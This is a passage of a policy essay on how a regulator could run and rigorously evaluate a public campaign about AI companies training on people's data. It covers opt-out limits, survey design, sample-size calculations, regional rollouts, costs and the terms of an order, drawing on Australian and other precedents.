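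The principle is plausible, but even its most famous success is disputed. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles improved kitchens and reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the admissions data and attributed the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region, so the grades may not have made anyone safer.

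If Fung, Graham and Weil are right, the best time to tell users about AI training is when they are about to send their first message, with a choice beside the text. The privacy panel did something similar, and students used the parts that helped them with the message they were writing. A television advertisement reaches people when they have no decision to make, although a code that opens the right setting would bring the decision closer. Non-users have no such moment, because nothing in their daily lives prompts them to ask whether an AI company has their old forum posts.

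### What opting out cannot do

Even an opt-out that works perfectly does not change models already trained on someone's data. Training spreads the influence of each text across billions of numbers, so no single part of a model holds one person's posts. A developer can delete the posts and retrain from the beginning, but will not do so for every request. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the effect of particular data without full retraining, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

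A company can more easily stop the model from producing certain words. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to produce any of a few names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who it had falsely said went to prison for bribery. Such a filter can prevent further harm, but the model may still contain the false association, and the filter also affects anyone else with the same name.

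People also can't opt out for their friends or relatives. If a woman turns off training and her brother asks a chatbot how to help her with her depression, his settings determine whether the company may train on what he wrote about her. An objection to one developer also does not bind the others. Many developers use large collections of public web pages, such as Common Crawl, which can keep a copy of a forum post after its author deletes it. A developer also cannot recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download.

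## How a campaign about AI data could be tested

Suppose a regulator orders a six-month national campaign about AI training and wants to know whether it worked. The regulator has to decide what to measure, and in whom, before the first advertisement runs, because nobody can find out later what people knew before the campaign.

### What to measure, and in whom

The main outcome should be tested knowledge. A short campaign could probably teach about three facts, and a survey could test them with these questions:

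1. If someone uses ChatGPT's free plan and never changes the settings, may OpenAI train its models on her chats? (Yes.)
2. If she then switches training off, does that remove her old chats from models OpenAI has already trained? (No.)
3. May an AI company have trained its models on public posts by someone who has never used a chatbot? (Yes.)

Each question needs a "don't know" option. Someone guessing at random would get one question right half the time but all three only one time in eight, so the main result should be the share of people who get all three right. A fourth question could cover something the advertisements leave out, such as how long companies keep chats. If correct answers to that question rise just as much, people probably learned the answers to all four from the news.

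The second outcome is whether people can find the opt-out. An interviewer can ask chatbot users to open the chatbot they use most and find the training setting within three minutes, and ask non-users to find a company's objection form. This takes longer than a survey question, but 400 people would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about 5 percentage points.

The third outcome is the number of people who opt out, which the company can count from its own records. It would report weekly totals for each region, counting accounts that switched training off separately from objections by people without an account. It should report only totals, because a campaign about personal data should not create a new file on who objected. Researchers have used computer records to measure the effects of a campaign before. In *The effectiveness of public health advertisements to promote health*,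 Yom-Tov, Shembekar and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned people using a search engine to see health advertisements or the usual ones, then checked what they searched for. Of those who saw the health advertisements, 48% later looked for information about weight loss, compared with 32% of the others.

Users and non-users need separate samples, because a gain among users could hide a complete failure among non-users. Online panels are a poor source for either group, because their members seem to use chatbots more than other people do and they exclude people who are offline. A random sample from a population register, interviewed by telephone or at home, would be better.

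The interviews should take place just before the campaign, at its end and six months later. Each round needs new people, since being asked about AI training could prompt someone to look it up.

### How many people to interview

This example uses invented but cautious figures. Suppose 30% of adults can answer all three questions correctly before the campaign. The campaign reaches 40% of adults, about the share who remembered the American tobacco statements in early 2018. Among the people it reaches, the share with three correct answers rises by 10 points, and nobody else learns anything. The share of all adults with three correct answers then rises by 4 points (0.4 × 10), from 30% to 34%.

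Suppose also that one in ten of the people who learned the facts opts out. The share of adults who have opted out would then rise by 0.4 percentage points, say from 5% to 5.4%.

A survey must be large enough to distinguish such changes from chance. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that the survey would detect a real change of the expected size four times out of five, and would report a change that had not happened only one time in twenty. If p₁ is the share before and p₂ the share after, the number of people needed in each round is:

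n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For knowledge, n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2244) ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,130 people. For opting out, the same formula gives about 48,300, because the change is a tenth of the size and the formula divides by its square.

Neither figure allows for the background trend. Leaving some regions out of the campaign as a comparison would account for it, but the result would then depend on four percentages instead of two (before and after, in each kind of region). Each percentage has its own sampling error, so each of the four groups has to be larger.

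| Outcome | Before | After | People per round, no comparison regions | People in each of four groups, with comparison regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts correct | 30% | 34% | 2,130 | 4,190 |
| Opted out | 5% | 5.4% | 48,300 | 94,900 |

The last column assumes that nothing changes in the comparison regions. Its figures are also minimums, because people in the same region see the same local news, so their answers tend to change together. Spreading the interviews over many regions reduces this problem, but interviewing more people in one region does not.

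The best reason to require the company's own counts of opt-outs is that a survey would need to interview 380,000 people, which no regulator will do. A survey of knowledge is feasible, but it needs a larger sample than an ordinary opinion poll. With 1,000 people per round, it would miss a real 4-point gain about half the time.

### Before-and-after polls

Polling the public before and after a campaign is the simplest design. Australia used it in 2018, when it moved My Health Record, its national system of online patient records, from opt-in to opt-out. The law made the agency running the system responsible for educating the public about it. This mandated campaign about an opt-out for personal data is probably the closest precedent for one about AI.

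The agency had A$27.75 million for communication and later received another A$5 million for television, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Between June 2018 and February 2019, the share of people who knew they could opt out rose from 16.5% to 69.2%.

That is a large rise, but there was no comparison region, and by the end 75% of people had heard about the system through the media, which were also reporting on a political dispute over its privacy. The polls therefore can't separate the effect of the advertising from the effect of the dispute.

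They also measured recognition. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Transitioning from opt-in to opt-out*, the agency surveyed 1,000 people a week, but its chief executive told senators that it did not explicitly monitor how many understood that they could restrict access to their records. By September 2018, about 0.25% of people with a record had restricted access. The senators asked for more openness about how the agency was tracking understanding.

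Holt, MacGibbon and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Australia's My Health Record and factors associated with opting out*, surveyed 2,240 Australians in 2020 and found that 71.2% said they knew little about the system. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and the sample probably does not represent the country, since 29.4% had opted out or deleted their record, about three times the national share. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the campaign left most Australians well informed.

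### Randomised online advertising

A social media platform can withhold an advertisement from randomly chosen users and then survey both groups, which separates the advertisement's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, at little cost. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 such experiments on Facebook and Instagram, all about COVID-19 vaccines. On average, the advertisements raised the share of people who gave the desired answer by 0.55 percentage points, from 55.7%. The average campaign cost about $105,000, and changing one person's answer cost about $3.41.

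The largest gain was in how much people said they knew about getting vaccinated, which rose by 1.23 percentage points. The surveys did not test that knowledge. If advertisements about AI raised tested knowledge by the same amount from 30%, an evaluator would need about 22,000 people in each group to detect it. The platform capped the number of survey responses, and the average experiment had about 1,860. Only 99 of the 819 experiments found a significant effect at the 10% level, and chance alone would have produced about 82. An organisation that ran one such experiment and found no effect would therefore have learned very little about whether its campaign worked.

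People remember advertisements much more readily than they change their minds. In *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, a study of five campaigns, the most successful one raised the share of people who remembered the advertising by 11.6 points, but no campaign raised belief that vaccination is important by more than 3.2 points.

Random assignment is also easy to spoil. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tests of short Instagram videos on Americans who did not follow the news. They divided users into groups by birth month, but Meta's system then delivered the advertisements to a different mix of ages and genders in each group. They also compared people who had watched at least half of a video with an unfiltered control group. In one test, 74% of the viewers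 considered the 2020 presidential election legitimate, against 21% of the control group. A silent video of 10 to 15 seconds is very unlikely to have moved opinion by 53 points on such a divisive question, so much of the gap probably existed beforehand. Wertz and colleagues say that they cannot make strong causal claims.

This design has two further drawbacks for a campaign about AI data. It leaves out people who don't use social media, many of whom are among those a national campaign most needs to reach. And Meta, which trains AI on its users' posts, would run the test of a campaign about its own practices.

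### Launching region by region

A regional launch can test radio, television and newspapers as well as online advertising. *The Media or the Message* (2023) evaluated a family planning campaign that ran for two and a half years on 8 of 16 local radio stations in Burkina Faso. Use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage points in the campaign areas. The researchers also gave radios to some women. In areas without the campaign, contraceptive use was 5.2 percentage points lower among women given radios than among those who weren't. Ordinary broadcasting was apparently reducing contraceptive use, an effect that would have been missed without the comparison areas. Extending the campaign to the whole country cost about $7.70 for each additional woman using contraception.

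Australia also tried its opt-out health record system in two regions first, in 2016. The trials covered about a million people and cost A$51 million, of which A$1.4 million went to an outside evaluator, according to a news report reprinted by AusHealthIT (2016). Only 1.9% of people opted out. iTnews' *All Australians are likely to get an automatic e-health record* reported that a health department spokesperson called this a good indication that the community accepted the approach. But local publicity had only properly begun in May, and people had to decide by 27 May, according to the evaluation quoted in the Australian Privacy Foundation's *APF Submission to Review of My Health Record* (2020). Many of those who stayed in may not have known they could opt out.

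When the scheme went national, with a longer deadline and far more publicity than the trials, 90.1% of people stayed in (Australian Government, 2020), so about 10% opted out. A pilot can therefore underestimate opt-outs by a factor of five if it does not reproduce the publicity, including negative publicity, that a national launch attracts. The low figure in the trials also confirms that the number of opt-outs is a poor measure of a campaign's success.

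It is still normal to begin a campaign with a pilot. In February 2026 the British government launched "You Won't Know Until You Ask" in Yorkshire and the Midlands, encouraging parents to talk to their children about what they see online. The government wanted to learn from families there before considering a national campaign, according to Creative Salon's *You Won't Know Until You Ask*.

The main difficulty in testing an AI campaign is the follow-up six months later. Suppose half of Italy's 20 regions, chosen at random, get the campaign from January to June and the other half from July to December. In June, evaluators can compare the early regions with the late ones, which haven't had the campaign yet. By December every region has had it, so there is no untreated group left to compare. The evaluators can still estimate how much the early regions have forgotten if they assume that the campaign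 worked equally well in both halves. If the early regions gained 4 points by June, and the late regions are 3 points ahead of them in December, about 1 point of the early gain remains.

A regulator should prefer this design for the main test, with online experiments beforehand to choose the wording. Ofcom's *Evaluation Toolkit* (2023), a guide for people who run media literacy projects, also advises comparing participants with non-participants where possible. The current version includes a bank of 27 outcomes and sample survey questions.

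### What it would cost

Teaching 4% of Italy's roughly 50 million adults would cost about $7 million at $3.41 per person, the price in the vaccine experiments. Australia's campaign cost about A$1.30 per resident, which would come to nearly €50 million for Italy at the exchange rate of the time. That is more than the maximum fine of about €38 million that the Garante could have imposed on OpenAI for disobeying its 2023 order. The two estimates differ so much partly because only Australia was trying to reach everyone.

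The regional test needs three rounds of interviews in two sets of regions, with 4,190 people per set in each round, or about 25,000 interviews in total. At an assumed $40 each, they would cost about $1 million, and separate results for users and non-users would double that. Evaluation took about 3% of the budget in the Australian trials and about 4% in the American anti-drug campaign. Here it would take around 15% of a $7 million campaign, because the number of interviews depends on how small the expected effect is, not on the advertising budget. A test this thorough makes no sense for a campaign that costs only a few hundred thousand. UK Parliament's *FOI Campaigns Review Decision Table* (2025) lists several that small, including £108,500 for one about people who let criminals move money through their bank accounts. A regulator with so small a budget would do better to use results from a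 larger campaign elsewhere.

### Who should write, deliver and pay for the message

The regulator should write the text, and the company should have to supply and confirm the facts. Even well-meaning officials can misjudge how people will read a message. *Before It Goes Public*, by the Singaporean government agency GovTech, describes a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. It showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children while the only man sat on the sofa, and the public discussed this portrayal instead of the virus. GovTech now tests draft messages on AI personas, simulated citizens that flag possible misreadings. This is a cheap first check, but a language model that can explain AI training is a poor substitute for a pensioner who has never heard of it, so real people should also see the text before it runs.

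It is less clear whose name should appear on the campaign. Only 27% of Americans trust their federal government, according to a poll cited in Gordon's *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (2026). The same share trust businesses to use AI responsibly, though the two questions are not equivalent. Another messenger may do better than government or business. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* reports a pandemic experiment with Facebook advertisements in which doctors and nurses asked people to limit their holiday travel. The experiment randomly varied which American counties and postal areas saw more of the advertisements. Consumer organisations or librarians might play a similar role for AI data. A regulator could compare messengers by running the same text online under three names and testing what people learned from each.

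A company that has broken the law should pay for the campaign that follows, but it should not buy the airtime itself. When the tobacco companies bought the airtime, they bought very little. It would be safer for the company to pay a fixed sum into an account that the regulator's own agency uses to buy the advertising. One company should not have to pay for a campaign about the whole industry. A levy on all large developers would be fairer, but it would need a new law. Until one passes, the money would have to come from the authority's own budget.

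### Keeping the instructions correct

The Australian government changed the rules of the scheme partway through its campaign. The country's college of psychiatrists told senators that some of the information people had received was now out of date. AI companies change their products more often than governments change laws, so anyone running a six-month campaign about AI data should expect the same problem.

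The advertisements should contain only facts that change slowly, such as that most large chatbot companies train on chats unless the user objects. A code or short web address would lead to a page run by the regulator, with the current steps for objecting in each product and the date when someone last checked them. Staff could follow the steps on a test account every week. Companies should have to give two weeks' notice before they move or rename the setting for objecting.

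The survey has the same problem. If OpenAI stopped training on free accounts by default in the fourth month, the correct answer to the first question would change from yes to no, and a well-informed person might give either answer. The evaluators should record the correct answer on the date of each interview and be ready to drop the question.

### What an order could require

In 2024 the Garante asked OpenAI to report afterwards only what was useful for judging compliance. A future order could specify the test as well as the campaign:

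- a minimum reach among non-users and a minimum number of exposures per week, which broadcasters and publishers already measure
- an independent evaluator whom the regulator chooses and the campaign budget pays
- a first round of interviews before any advertisement runs
- publication of the questionnaire, the sample sizes and the main outcome before the launch
- weekly opt-out totals from the company, by region
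- publication of the full results within three months of each round, whatever they show, with no right for the company to block them

The company should face a penalty if it misses the exposure target, which it can fix by spending more, but not if people fail to learn, since it did not write the text. If exposure falls short, the simplest remedy is more advertising until the company meets the target.

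The publication clause has to be explicit. OpenAI argued in Rome that penalties must be lawful and clearly defined, and a court could well find that a general duty to report does not include paying for a survey and publishing it. The clause also has to bind the regulator, which may be just as reluctant to publicise a failure. Ofcom set a good example when it published an independent evaluation of its own media literacy work halfway through its three-year strategy. But it can't make companies do the same, because its media literacy recommendations to online services are not enforceable, as one of its directors confirmed in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from Kate Davies* (2026).

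### Whether people should have to wait for proof

There is a serious argument against testing a campaign first. If people are entitled to know that a company has probably trained its models on their data, they are entitled to know now, and a regulator that spends a year on pilots is withholding that information. The delay also does practical harm, because people who object can only keep their data out of future training. A company could also use the demand for evidence against the regulator by arguing in court that a campaign with no proven effect is disproportionate.

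Most of the testing need not delay a campaign. The deadlines in the 2024 order left OpenAI more than three months to prepare, enough time to write a questionnaire and carry out the first interviews. A regulator can start a campaign without results and use them later to decide whether to extend or repeat it. The entitlement argument is also a reason to measure, because a regulator can't tell whether it has informed people without asking them what they know.

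The objection is valid for the regional launch, which makes half the country wait six months. A regulator could avoid this by running a basic campaign everywhere from the first day and a heavier one in randomly chosen regions. It would then learn what the extra repetition adds, but the difference would be smaller and harder to detect. If the basic campaign raised knowledge by 2 points and the heavy one by 4, each of the four groups would need about 16,900 people instead of 4,190. A regulator that can't afford that many interviews should run the full campaign everywhere at once and settle for before-and-after interviews. The question about a fact the advertisements leave out would then be its only check on the background trend.
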